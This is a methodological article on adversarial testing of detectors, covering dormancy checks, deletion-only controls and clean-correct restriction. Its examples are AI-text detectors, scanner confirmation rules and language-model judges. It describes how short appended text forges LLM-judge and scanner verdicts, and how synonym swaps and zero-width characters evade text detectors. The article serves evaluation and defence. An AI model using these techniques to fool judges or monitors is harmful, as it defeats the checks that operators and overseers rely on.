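# Controls for trivially robust detectors in adversarial evaluation: dormancy, deletion-only edits and restriction to clean-correct instances

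## What an adversarial test of a detector measures

A detector is any procedure, whether a hand-written rule or a trained model, that takes an input and either fires or does not. Examples include spam filters, smoke alarms, vulnerability scanners and programs that flag essays as machine-written. Adversarial evaluation means editing a detector's inputs as an opponent might and counting how often a correct verdict becomes wrong. Some of the early cases came from spam filtering. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST, dates attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. Attacks on neural networks that classify images followed about a decade later.

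People call a detector robust when such edits don't change its verdicts. Unchanged verdicts are a good sign only if the detector resisted the edits, and verdicts can also stay the same for more trivial reasons.

### The parts of a test

A test starts from labelled inputs. Those on which the detector should fire are positive instances, and those on which it should stay silent are negative instances. For a spam filter, the positives are spam and the negatives are ordinary mail. The labels can be wrong. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) found that 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human in a prepared evaluation set from DetectRL, a benchmark for AI-text detectors, contained machine text. A detector that correctly flagged those 336 records would have been marked wrong.

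Many detectors compute a score first, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Write S(x) for the score of input x and t for the threshold: the detector fires when S(x) is above t. (Some rules skip the score. A rule that searches a web page for a particular word either finds it or doesn't.)

The tester then runs the detector on the unedited inputs and records every verdict. This clean run is the baseline for everything that follows, and it can matter more than the attack. In Shill and Nandi's clean run, Binoculars, an AI-text detector that compares how two language models rate a text, perfectly separated ChatGPT's output from human writing but did worse than chance on text sampled from MPT, an older open model. The gap between those two results is about three times the drop in performance that the worst attack on Binoculars caused.

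The tester then edits each input x to produce x′ and runs the detector again on the edited inputs. The edit has a budget, which limits how much of the input it may change. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a successful edit, which is that x′ lies close to x by some chosen measure of distance and the classifier gets x′ wrong. For images, the distance can be the number of pixels that changed or the largest change to any one pixel. Text has no equally good measure of distance, so researchers report proxies. One of Shill and Nandi's attacks replaced a median of 21% of the words in a document with synonyms, and the result scored 0.92 for sentence similarity to the original, against 0.87 for machine paraphrase.

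A budget limits the edits so that the true label stays the same. If an attacker deletes the whole sales pitch from a spam message, the remaining email is nearly blank, and a filter that lets it through has not made a mistake.

### From scores to rates

The true positive rate is the share of positive instances on which the detector fires, and the false positive rate is the share of negative instances on which it fires. Both depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, a spam detector catches more spam but also flags more ordinary mail. The threshold in use is called the operating point, and testers usually choose it by fixing an acceptable false positive rate.

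To get a false alarm rate of 1%, Shill and Nandi set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on half of their clean human documents. They measured everything on the other half, where the thresholds flagged 1.1% of human documents in one corpus and 0.9% in the other. A rate near 1% is guaranteed only for text like the text used to set the threshold. At the same setting, a trained detector called RADAR flagged 61% of human passages cut to 50 words. The threshold also has to stay the same between the clean run and the attacked run. DetectRL's own protocol refits it for every attack, and Shill and Nandi point out that a refitted threshold cannot show a rise in false alarms.

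AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a popular summary that doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

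AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors but misleading as a measure of attacks, because it can rise while the detector catches fewer machine texts. In a toy example, four human texts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, five machine texts score 0, 2.5, 5, 6 and 7, and the detector flags any text that scores above 4.5. It catches three of the five machine texts, a true positive rate of 60%. The machine text scores higher in 14 of the 20 possible pairs of one human and one machine text, so AUROC is 0.70. An attack then changes the machine scores to 3.5, 3.6, 4.2, 4.6 and 4.8. The machine text now scores higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so AUROC rises to 0.90, but the detector catches only two machine texts, a true positive rate of 40%. The attack raised the two lowest machine scores above most of the human scores, which increased AUROC, and lowered the three highest, one of which fell below the threshold.

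Paraphrasing had a similar effect on Binoculars in Shill and Nandi's experiments. AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while the true positive rate at the 1% setting fell from 0.74 to 0.68. Anyone who deploys the detector at that setting will therefore catch a smaller share of machine-generated text after paraphrasing, despite the higher AUROC.

Two further numbers describe the attack itself. Accuracy under attack is the share of instances with the right verdict in the second run. Attack success rate is the share of attacked instances whose verdict flips from right to wrong. It means little unless the tester states the denominator, because the rate for the same attack on the same model can change with the denominator. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on fooling radar image recognition, divides by the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues,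 2025), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, divides by the whole test set and counts an input that the model already got wrong as a success at a budget of zero.

### Evasion and false confirmation

An attacker can want silence or noise. Evasion makes a detector fall silent on a positive instance: a spammer rewords a pitch until the filter lets it through. False confirmation makes a detector fire on a negative instance: someone holds a smouldering match under a smoke alarm, and a hotel empties although nothing is on fire. (Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" for any edit at test time that changes a model's prediction, which takes in both. The narrower sense is more useful for detectors, where the two errors have different victims.)

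Evasion is the familiar threat, and it doesn't require sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the model had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used fairly simple techniques, such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

False confirmation gets less attention, but attackers have clear motives for causing it. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) describes "spoofing", in which a person writes derogatory text that a detector will attribute to a language model, to damage the reputation of the model's developer. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) targets a detector that flags attacks on a text classifier. The edited texts set off the detector but leave the classifier's answer correct. Under this attack, one detector had false positive rates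 between 40% and 80%, depending on the dataset, which gives an operator good reason to switch it off.

Whether an edit makes a detector flag more or fewer texts depends on the detector. After words were replaced with synonyms, the detectors that score a text by its word probabilities caught far fewer machine texts and flagged at most 0.3% of human texts edited the same way. Inserting invisible zero-width characters had the opposite effect on the simplest of these detectors, which scores a text by its average log-likelihood under a language model. Its true positive rate rose from 0.21 to 0.95, but it also flagged 98% of human texts with the same characters inserted.

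A test that edits only the machine texts doesn't measure how the detector responds to edited human texts. In such a test, this detector's AUROC rises from 0.752 to 0.996. When both classes are edited, it drops to 0.576. Across nine detectors and two corpora, Shill and Nandi found that editing only the machine texts raised AUROC in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and attack. None of the 39 was still a significant gain when the human texts received the same edits.

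The clean run sorts every instance into one of four outcomes, and each direction of attack has only one of them to work on.

| Outcome in the clean run | True label | Clean verdict | Open to evasion? | Open to false confirmation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | positive | fires | yes, if the edit silences the detector | no |
| Miss | positive | silent | no, the detector is already silent | no, firing here would be correct |
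| Correct silence | negative | silent | no, silence here is correct | yes, if the edit makes the detector fire |
| False alarm | negative | fires | no, silence here would be correct | no, the detector is already firing |

Hits and correct silences together form the clean-correct set. On 100 machine texts and 100 human texts, Binoculars, with a clean true positive rate of 0.74 and false positive rate of 0.01, would produce 74 hits, 26 misses, 99 correct silences and 1 false alarm. Evasion could then overturn at most 74 verdicts, and false confirmation at most 99. For the log-likelihood detector, which has a clean true positive rate of 0.21, evasion could overturn at most 21.

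Misses and false alarms can still change in the second run. An edit may accidentally turn a miss into a hit, which is how the zero-width characters raised that detector's score from 0.21 to 0.95. The verdict changes but the evader hasn't succeeded, so a tester who only counts changed verdicts will get the wrong answer.

### What an unchanged verdict can mean

Suppose a tester edits 100 spam messages, runs the filter again, and gets the same 100 verdicts as before. The filter may be resistant, meaning that it relies on something the edits could not disguise, but the unchanged verdicts are consistent with at least three other explanations.

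The filter may never fire. If it flagged none of the 100 messages in the clean run, no edit could have lowered that number. Shill and Nandi's results for RADAR are close to this case. On human texts with zero-width characters, RADAR's false positive rate was 0.00, and a tester who looked at that number alone would report complete resistance to false confirmation. But its true positive rate on machine texts with the same characters was also 0.00, down from 0.24, so RADAR had stopped flagging anything.

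Alternatively, the filter may work in general but have been wrong about these particular messages before the attack. If it is still wrong about them afterwards, its verdicts have not changed. Such instances can also distort the result in the attacker's favour, if the tester counts wrong verdicts after the attack without subtracting those from before it. *RedHerring Attack* includes a similar caution. On one news dataset a detector mislabelled 685 attacked texts, but the detectors in that study were already making mistakes before the attack, so not all 685 errors can be attributed to it.

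The last possibility is that the edit did nothing. Under an edit in Shill and Nandi's collection that targets numbers, Binoculars' true positive rate fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, but the edit found nothing to alter in 47% of the documents. An edit can also change the input and still be too weak to threaten the detector. Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen published defences whose evaluations had reported robustness, and broke all of them with better-designed attacks. In one case, accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0.16%.

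The result of the second run is not enough to tell these cases apart. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) apply three controls to this problem in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, a study of security scanners. A dormancy check establishes that the detector fires on at least some of the real instances it should catch. Restriction to clean-correct instances limits the attack to inputs that the detector judged correctly in the clean run. A deletion-only arm repeats the test with edits that only remove content.

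## A 2026 study that used all three controls

A vulnerability scanner sends requests to a website or other online service and decides from the replies whether an attack would succeed. The service writes those replies, so someone who controls it might be able to make the scanner report a vulnerability that doesn't exist. In a September 2026 preprint, Fujiyama and Shamim measure how easily this false confirmation can happen. Their positives are real vulnerabilities, and their negatives are exchanges that exposed nothing.

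The 2026 study tested a scanner for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The scanner works in four stages: it generates possible attacks, a language model judges the findings, fixed rules try to confirm them, and a last stage measures the results. A finding must pass one of the rules before the scanner labels it "confirmed by observation" and reports it as fact. The scanner treats the language model's judgement only as an opinion.

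The attacker in the study can write the body of a reply and choose its headers and its status code, the number that indicates whether a request succeeded. An attacker could gain this control by, for example, breaking into a supplier whose content the service passes on. The attacker cannot control the random values that the scanner generates for each run, callbacks to the scanner's own server, or data that the scanner reads back from the target in a separate request.

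### Predicting which rules an attacker can forge

Before attacking a rule, Fujiyama and Shamim read its source code and assign it two binary values. R is 1 if anything the attacker controls reaches the decision, and K is 1 if the attacker can know the value that the rule looks for. Their product, G = R × K, predicts whether an attacker can forge a match. A rule that searches the reply for a fixed word has G = 1, so an attacker should be able to forge a match. A rule that waits for a callback to the scanner's own server has G = 0.

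The scanner has 15 confirmation rules. Nine were forgeable, and G separated those nine from the other six. A criterion can easily fit the cases it was developed on, so the study also tested G on 16 held-out rules. Before writing any attacks, Fujiyama and Shamim predicted from each rule's source code whether it was forgeable, and stored a cryptographic hash of the predictions so that any later change could be detected. All 16 predictions were right.

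The study's largest test used public rules from Nuclei, a scanner whose users contribute templates. Each template describes a request to send and what to look for in the reply. The test covered 11,137 templates by 1,611 contributors, containing 12,203 confirmation rules. According to ProjectDiscovery's *Matchers*, the scanner's official documentation, these rules can compare a reply's status code and size, or search it for words and patterns. They search the body unless the template names another part, and a list of words matches if any one of them appears. The attacker in this study can write everything these rules check, and in 95.8% of the public rules the decision depends on nothing else.

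A program built forgeries from the rules' specifications. The forgeries succeeded against 10,325 of the 10,340 rules that G marked as forgeable and none of the 585 that G marked as safe, so G's predictions were correct for 10,910 of 10,925 rules, or 99.9%. The result for the 585 safe rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read a channel that the study's attacker cannot write to and therefore resist forgery by definition. Nobody ran the forgeries against live hosts. The abstract applies the 99.9% to all 12,203 rules, but the scored set leaves out 121 that Fujiyama and Shamim disqualified for firing on a benign page and another 1,157 that are in neither group.

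### How the pools of evidence relate

The rest of the study uses recorded evidence. Live scans of five target families produced 457 distinct instances, from which Fujiyama and Shamim drew a stratified pool of 200. Their results have several denominators, all of which come from a few sorting steps.

| Number | What it counts | Where the study uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The stratified pool | Clean runs of the rules |
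| 39 | Instances in the pool that the scanner's own rules confirm without any edit | Positives, for measuring sensitivity |
| 31 | Those of the 39 that have a verdict from every language model | Comparisons between rules and models |
| 161 | The other instances in the pool, on which the attacked rule stays silent | Attacks on six versions of that rule |
| 147 | Instances on which the rule and all eight language-model judges stay silent | Curves comparing the rule with the judges |
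| 1,932 | Attacked negatives | Comparison of hardened rules |

The first split adds up to 200 (39 + 161). The 147 are apparently the instances left from the 161 after removing every one that at least one judge had already confirmed in the clean run, which would be 14. Comparing detectors on a shared set is fairer because no detector faces an easier set than another. The 1,932 equals 161 × 12, which suggests that each negative appears in 12 attacked versions.

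The percentages from these pools aren't interchangeable. On the 147 instances, the rule's false confirmation rate reached 100%. In a separate search on the 161, the forgeries succeeded in 88% of cases, or about 142. If the 147 are part of the 161, the two figures cannot both describe the same rule under the same attack.

### Where the controls enter

The dormancy check changed which rule the study attacked. Fujiyama and Shamim had begun with a small test on ten cases, using an approach from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which showed that a language model can mark short answers with no content as correct. The approach worked against the scanner's rule for SQL injection (an attack that smuggles database commands into a request) in all ten cases. It worked against the most affected of five judges in two cases, and against three of the judges in none.

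The SQL injection rule was dormant. The evidence in the pool concerns authorisation, meaning who may see which data, and the rule had returned "inconclusive" on every real finding in it. So although the rule seemed far weaker than the models, forging it showed only that it could be activated. Fujiyama and Shamim therefore turned to a rule that fires in practice. It looks for sensitive data in replies to users who haven't logged in, and it fired on 39 of the 200 instances.

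Restriction to the clean-correct set is built into the formula for attack success. For a detector A, let N be the instances on which A stays silent in the clean run. The budget α is the fraction of the reply's body that the attacker may write. The false-confirmation rate is then

F(α) = (instances in N that some allowed addition within budget α makes A confirm) ÷ (all instances in N).

The six versions of the login rule that Fujiyama and Shamim wrote show how much the restriction to clean-correct instances matters. One searches the text for words, others parse the reply and inspect its fields, and two look for any value shaped like a credential. The simpler of those two fires on 79% of the 161 negatives before any edits, because ordinary identifiers look much like credentials.

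In the study's grid of attack conditions, which keeps all 161 cases as the denominator, that version scores 80% under the strongest attack. It fired on nearly as many cases before the attack, so the 80% alone is not evidence that an attacker can forge it at will. A second experiment searched for forgeries only among each version's own clean negatives. That left 34 cases for this version, and the search succeeded on six of them (18%). The refined credential version, which excludes common identifier formats, had 55 clean negatives, and the search succeeded on 49% of them. The word-searching version kept all 161 cases, and the search succeeded on 88%.

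The credential versions are still poor detectors because they had high false alarm rates on unedited traffic. They were the only two of the six versions that no plain-text addition could forge, so none of the six was both precise and hard to forge.

Disqualifying the 121 public rules that fired on a benign page applied the same control to rules instead of instances.

The last control, deletion, cut replies short without adding anything. It flipped 0 of 161 cases and none of the 16 held-out rules, so the false confirmations came from what the attacker added, not from missing evidence. The Methods section says that the zero holds "on every arm", but the detailed results report a zero only for the six versions of the rule. They give no deletion figure for any of the four judges in the same experiment, so the control covers only the rules.

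### The rule against the language models

Eight open-weight language models with 6.7 to 16 billion parameters served as judges in the main comparison. Each read the evidence and decided whether to confirm the finding. Fujiyama and Shamim measured F at 13 budgets for each judge and for the rule, on the shared pool of 147.

They summarised each curve with two numbers. One is the normalised area under it, which is roughly the average share of forged verdicts across all budgets. The other is the breakpoint, the smallest budget at which F has climbed half of the way from its lowest value to its highest. To avoid reading a break into random variation, they called a curve flat unless its total rise exceeded a noise floor:

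ε = max(0.05, 2√(F̄(1 − F̄)/n), 2/n),

where F̄ is the mean rate and n is the number of cases behind each point. With 147 cases the floor is never below five percentage points, and it goes up to about eight when the mean rate is near one half.

| Detector | Rise in false confirmations | Area under the curve | Breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that reads the body | 100 points | 0.980 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 points | 0.372 | 50% |
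| Mistral 7B | 68 points | 0.332 | 50% |
| Phi-4 14B | 54 points | 0.199 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 points | 0.293 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22 points | 0.090 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 3 points | 0.003 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3 points | 0.002 | none |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 1 point | 0.000 | none |

The rule breaks when the attacker writes 2% of the reply, while the judges break at a median of 50%. This comparison, the study's best known, goes against the common assumption that a fixed rule is harder to fool than a language model. The median covers only the five judges that broke. If the three flat judges are counted as breaking later than the rest, the median of all eight lies between 50% and 60%, so leaving them out did not make the judges look more robust.

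A breakpoint is relative to each detector's own worst result, though. For the rule, reaching it means that at least half of the 147 verdicts are wrong. Qwen2.5 14B reaches its breakpoint with only about 11% of verdicts wrong, because its curve never rises by more than 22 points. Parameter count didn't explain which judges held up (its correlation with area was −0.19, p = 0.65).

The three flat curves need a dormancy check because a judge that never confirms anything would also have a flat curve. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 passes, since it confirmed 61% of the 31 real findings. The study's sensitivity figures cover six judges, all of which confirmed at least 58%, but not the two smaller coding models with flat curves. Those two models could be resistant or just reluctant to confirm findings.

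Even DeepSeek-Coder-V2's curve doesn't prove resistance. The curves use a fixed list of additions, so Fujiyama and Shamim also ran a search that adapts to the detector and then shortens whatever works. It looks for

b* = the length, in characters, of the shortest addition that makes the detector confirm.

On 12 cases, this search forged DeepSeek-Coder-V2's verdict 67% of the time, with a median length of 79 characters, compared with 0% for the fixed list. The sample is very small, but eight successes are enough to show that the model's flat curve reflected the limits of the fixed list as much as the judge's robustness. The search forged the other three judges' verdicts in 67% to 75% of cases, at median lengths between 20 and 61 characters. Forging the rule's verdict took three characters. That is still the fewest, by a factor of roughly seven to 26, but the judges look much less safe than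 their curves suggest.

Fujiyama and Shamim also checked that the weakness exists outside recorded evidence. They served five invented replies from their own machine, fetched them with the scanner's software and applied its rule to them. None of the replies disclosed any data, but the scanner confirmed three as vulnerabilities. The demonstration doesn't measure how often a real attacker is in a position to do this.

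### The hardened rule and its cost

If forgery depends on the attacker writing the decisive value, the remedy is to take that value from somewhere the attacker can't write. The hardened rule does this where it can and asks for corroboration where it can't. It confirms a finding if

at least one rule with G = 0 fires, or at least two rules with G = 1 fire.

The hardened rule reduced attack success on the 1,932 attacked negatives from 97% to 0%. It also reduced sensitivity from 100% to 18%, confirming only 7 of the 39 real findings.

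Fujiyama and Shamim compared several ways of hardening, and the attack column alone can't distinguish them.

| The scanner confirms when | Attack success | Sensitivity, 5 constructed positives | Sensitivity, 39 real findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original rule is satisfied | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Two rules fire | 0% | 60% | 18% |
| Three rules fire | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A rule with G = 0 fires | 0% | 40% | 0% |
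| A rule with G = 0 fires, or two with G = 1 do (the hardened rule) | 0% | 100% | 18% |

Two more variants, one of which weights the signals, also let no attack through and confirmed none of the 39. So four of the six hardened policies had a perfect robustness score and were dormant on the real findings. The hardened rule is as sensitive as the original on the five constructed positives, which Fujiyama and Shamim made by hand, one for each type of signal. A sensitivity check that used only those examples would therefore have missed much of this dormancy.

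They attribute the loss to each real finding triggering only one rule, which leaves nothing to corroborate it. This explanation fits 32 of the 39 findings, but the other seven met the two-rule requirement, so they must have triggered more than one. A scanner whose findings usually produce several signals would lose less.

Fujiyama and Shamim therefore add a third verdict, escalation. When some rule fires but the hardened condition isn't met, the scanner sends the finding to a human analyst instead of dropping it. This keeps attack success at 0% and loses no real findings, but it takes up the analyst's time, and an attacker who can't forge a confirmation can still fill the analyst's queue. Fujiyama and Shamim say that escalations occur only under attack, because none of their clean negatives caused one, while 97% of the attacked negatives did. However, the 32 real findings that the hardened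 rule doesn't confirm also go to the analyst, even when there is no attack.

Adding language-model judges to the original rule doesn't help. One hybrid confirms a finding if either the rule or a majority of the judges does. It caught every real finding, but attackers forged its confirmation 99% of the time, slightly more often than with the rule alone.

These protections assume that the attacker is a third party. A hostile scanned host receives the callback address and the per-run values in the scanner's own requests and can use them. In that case, the program forged a further 569 of the public rules, leaving none that it could not forge. The answer to the study's opening question is therefore worst in the most literal case, where the system under test does the forging.

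### How far the results carry

The weakest part of the study is its labels. The 39 positives were confirmed by the scanner's own rules, which are the rules being tested, so the original rule has 100% sensitivity by construction. The clean-correct set has the same problem, because Fujiyama and Shamim treat the rule as correct on the 161 instances where it did not fire. If some of those contain real vulnerabilities that the rule missed, making it fire there would correct an error rather than forge a detection.

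Fujiyama and Shamim have prepared 50 blinded cases for two experts, who haven't yet labelled them. In a pilot, a language model read the same cases and agreed with the original rule on 73% of the 44 it could decide. The two credential versions, which had resisted the plain-text additions, agreed with the model on only 34% and 23%. Fujiyama and Shamim recognise that a model's labels are weak evidence in a study about whether models can be trusted to judge. But if around a quarter of the 161 forgeries were errors, most would still count.

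The evidence is also narrow, because 84% of the instances in the pool come from one application, and the vulnerable applications in it exist to teach security. Shamim works for OmiCore, the company that develops the scanner, and Fujiyama, a graduate student at Kyushu University, contributes to the company as an unpaid volunteer. Nine of the scanner's 15 rules failed, so they plainly didn't go easy on their own product. However, they also proposed the hardened rule, and no outsider has yet tried to overturn its 0% result. The code is available only on request, and the parts that implement attacks may be restricted.

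Finally, the judges were small models. Fujiyama and Shamim make no claim about the larger commercial models to which companies are most likely to send difficult cases, but there is some reason to expect the same kind of weakness in them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports false positive rates of up to 35% for GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, on answers with no content. However, GPT-4o is now old, and its task was marking answers, not confirming vulnerabilities.

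More recent evidence concerns the opposite case, evasion. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as security testers against a deliberately vulnerable web shop. They ran every task twice, once with the shop's real replies and once with a proxy that altered selected replies to hide the proof of a vulnerability. The vulnerability stayed in place, and the team checked beforehand that another route to the proof remained open. For SQL injection, the share of runs that found the proof and reported it properly fell from 44% with the real replies to 0% with the altered ones, even though the agents took a median of 14 more actions.

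Chen and colleagues also restricted their main measure to clean successes, counting only pairs in which the agent had verified the vulnerability with unaltered replies and then received altered ones. On a task about reading another customer's shopping basket, only 13 of the 21 pairs that had succeeded without interference and had a usable second result succeeded again. The overall success rate made the agent look nearly immune, falling only from 45.3% to 40.0%, because successes in other pairs offset most of the losses.

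## Why a detector that never fires cannot be meaningfully attacked

An evasion attack succeeds by turning a hit into a miss, so it cannot succeed against a detector that never fires. In a table of results, this can look like perfect robustness.

Suppose a tester runs the same attack against three detectors, using 200 machine-written essays as positives. Detector A flags 160 of the essays before the attack and 80 after it. Detector B flags two and then one, and detector C flags none either time. (The essays that A and B still flag afterwards are all ones they flagged before.)

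| Detector | Flagged before | Flagged after | Loss of true positive rate | Share of hits flipped | 95% interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 40 points | 80/160 = 50% | 42% to 58% |
| B | 2 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 0.5 points | 1/2 = 50% | 1% to 99% |
| C | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 points | 0/0, undefined | none |

C ranks first for smallest loss of true positive rate, with B just behind it and A far below both. But under attack A still catches 80 essays, B catches one and C catches none, so anyone who had to use one of them would choose A.

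Dividing by the number of hits instead of by all 200 essays corrects part of this. A and B now tie at 50%, but A's figure is based on 160 hits and B's on two. One flip out of two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, so B's result contains almost no information. C's rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Code that guards against division by zero often returns 0 instead, and a tester who doesn't notice will report that the attack never succeeded against C.

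### Dormancy in tests of false confirmation

When the attacker wants false confirmations, this problem doesn't show up in the calculation. The denominator is now the number of negatives on which the detector stays silent in the clean run, which for C is all of them. If no edit makes C fire on any of 200 negatives, its false-confirmation rate is 0%, with a 95% interval reaching only 1.8%. If C is a program that always stays silent, that perfect score is guaranteed by construction, however precise the measurement looks. Restricting the attack to clean-correct instances doesn't help, because silence is the right verdict on every negative.

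A dormant detector can also get the worst possible score. A rule may never fire on real data because a condition it checks for never occurs there, and an attacker who can create that condition can make the rule fire. This happened with the SQL injection rule that Fujiyama and Shamim set aside. The rule confirms a finding if the reply contains database error messages or if the status codes meet three conditions at once. Neither check confirmed anything in the 200 unedited instances. But the attacker only has to supply the conditions that don't already hold, so control of a single status code was enough to meet all three in 58% of the pool, and control of three fields was enough in all of it.

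Fujiyama and Shamim describe a rule like this as "trivially flipped", whereas C is trivially robust. Both results are void because a dormant detector makes no true detections. An operator should be able to use an attack success rate to judge how far to trust a detector's verdicts when someone may be tampering with the inputs. With no true detections to attack, a rate of 0% doesn't show that a real detection would survive, and a rate of 100% doesn't show that a working rule would be easy to fool.

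The study's test of the status-code check includes both kinds of void result. Of the check's six versions, one relies on a value that the attacker can't write and another reads data back from the server in a separate request. Neither fired under any condition, even on the unedited evidence, so their zeros, like C's, don't show that they resist the attack. The way they work gives good reason to think that both would resist it, but the test adds no evidence for this.

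The easy flips are still worth reporting as a security problem. If a rule never confirms anything real but an attacker can make it fire, an operator who leaves it on gets only false alarms from it. However, the rule may be dormant only on this evidence, and it might work well on traffic that contains real SQL injection.

### How to check for dormancy

The check comes before the attack and starts by fixing the false positive rate, because any detector that outputs a score will fire if the threshold is low enough. The rate on fresh negatives can still miss the target. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, tested seven AI-text detectors on three collections of human writing, each paired with text from three language models. They set each threshold on 500 human texts. A target of 1% allows at most five false alarms among 500 texts,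 few enough for chance to affect the rate on new texts. On 2,000 fresh human texts, the standard versions of the detectors had false positive rates between 0.0% and 2.5%.

Next, the tester runs the detector on real positives and reports the share on which it fires, with a confidence interval. A count of zero doesn't prove that the rate is zero, since C's 0 out of 200 is compatible with a true positive rate of up to 1.8%. The positives must be real because a detector can do well on examples made to suit it, as the scanner study's hardened rule did.

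The detector should then have to clear two minimums, which the tester sets before seeing any results. One is the number of hits. In a test of evasion, the hits are the denominator of the attack success rate, so they determine how precise that rate can be. For a 95% interval, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²,

where n is the number of hits, p is the expected share that the attack flips and m is the margin of error. The worst case is p = 0.5. For a margin of 10 points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 hits. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many, about 384.

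The less often a detector fires, the more positives a tester must collect to get the same number of hits. Getting 96 hits takes 120 positives for A, which fires on 80% of them, but 9,600 for B, which fires on 1%. B can be tested, but few testers will collect that many essays for a detector this poor.

The formula also assumes that the instances are independent. Li and colleagues made 26 texts from each source document, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole sources rather than single texts. The 39 real findings in the scanner study would give a margin of about 16 points in a test of evasion. The true margin would probably be wider because most of that study's evidence comes from one application.

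In a test of false confirmation, hits aren't part of the attack success rate, so the figure of 96 doesn't apply. The tester still needs enough positives to show that the detector works.

The other minimum is for the true positive rate, which is only meaningful when compared with the false positive rate. A program that fires at random 5% of the time has a true positive rate of 5%, and no edit will lower that rate because the program ignores its input.

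One of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested comes close to this. It measures entropy, which is how uncertain a language model is about each next word. On news articles continued by Granite, an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, it flagged 8.0% of the machine texts and 4.3% of the human ones. With 2,000 texts of each kind, that is 160 hits, as many as detector A has, and 86 false alarms. It therefore exceeds the minimum of 96 hits, and the difference between 8.0% and 4.3% is too large to be chance. But at its false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 86 of the 2,000 machine texts even if people had written them, which is more than half the number it did flag.

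So a statistically significant difference is not enough. There is no agreed minimum, and a sensible minimum depends on what the detector is for. A tester could require, for example, that a detector catch at least half of machine text at a false positive rate of 1%.

Averages can hide dormancy. The entropy detector's average true positive rate over the nine combinations of human text and language model was 23.4%, but individual rates ranged from 5.3% to 74.2%. Where the rate was 5.3%, the detector flagged 6.9% of the human texts, so it did worse than random guessing. A detector based on word ranks averaged 70.7%, even though it flagged human texts more often than machine texts in two of the nine combinations. The tester should therefore apply the check to each combination separately.

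### High thresholds and uninformative scores

A detector may never fire because its threshold is too high or because its score carries no information. A single true positive rate is not enough to tell which.

The rank detector shows the difference. For each word in a text, it counts how many other words a language model gave a higher probability, and a low average is its sign of machine writing. Li and colleagues ran it on paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built from Wikipedia, with continuations generated by two models.

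| Model that wrote the machine text | Machine / human texts flagged, 1% target | Machine / human texts flagged, 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.1% / 1.0% | 27.8% / 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.0% / 0.0% | 6.4% / 6.7% |

At the 1% target, the detector is useless in both rows. With a lower threshold, it catches more than a quarter of Mistral's texts, so its score does contain some information that was lost at the original threshold. For Qwen's texts, the lower threshold only makes the detector flag machine and human writing equally often. One possible reason is that language models train on Wikipedia, so the human paragraphs may be as predictable to them as their own output.

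An AUROC near 0.5 suggests an uninformative score, but AUROC also includes thresholds that produce too many false alarms to be usable. Li and colleagues therefore also report the average true positive rate over false positive rates from 0% to 5%. For the entropy detector, averaged over the nine combinations, AUROC was 0.65, but the average true positive rate in this range was only 18%.

A tester may fairly choose a new threshold if they do so before the attack, use clean data from outside the test set and keep the false positive rate at a level an operator would accept. It's unfair to lower the threshold after seeing which detectors survived, or to lower it for only one detector in a comparison.

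Even a fair change of threshold effectively produces a different detector. Lowering the threshold made the rank detector raise about four times as many false alarms on the SQuAD paragraphs paired with Mistral's texts. If a company has deployed the detector at the 1% setting, it is still dormant there, and the new result shows only what the company could get by accepting more false alarms. A rule that doesn't produce a score has no threshold to lower, so the company would not have this choice.

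The same caution applies when a detector flags human texts more often than machine texts. On SQuAD paragraphs continued by Granite, the detector based on average log-likelihood flagged 2.9% of machine texts and 5.9% of human ones. Reversing the direction of its score would have improved the result, but only someone who had seen the test results would know to do that. Li and colleagues had chosen each detector's direction beforehand, on separate data where necessary, and they kept the poor figure. For the entropy detector, high uncertainty counted as a sign of machine writing in five of the nine combinations and of human writing in the other four, which suggests that entropy isn't a dependable signal.

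### An image detector that passes the check and then goes dormant

In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) studied edits that make a detector mistake a synthetic image for a real one. They used a simple dormancy check to decide which detectors to attack. They started with the detectors in SIDBench, a software package, and measured each one's recall (true positive rate) on images from five generators.

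Several of the detectors had low recall before any attack. Awad and colleagues dropped them on the grounds that a further fall in recall would be a weak and possibly misleading sign that an attack had worked. They kept two detectors from the package, RINE and GramNet, and added two newer ones, D³ and SPAI. These four caught 90% of the unedited images on average, which left room for a large fall. When the attacker had full access to the detector, each of the three main attacks brought average recall below 2%.

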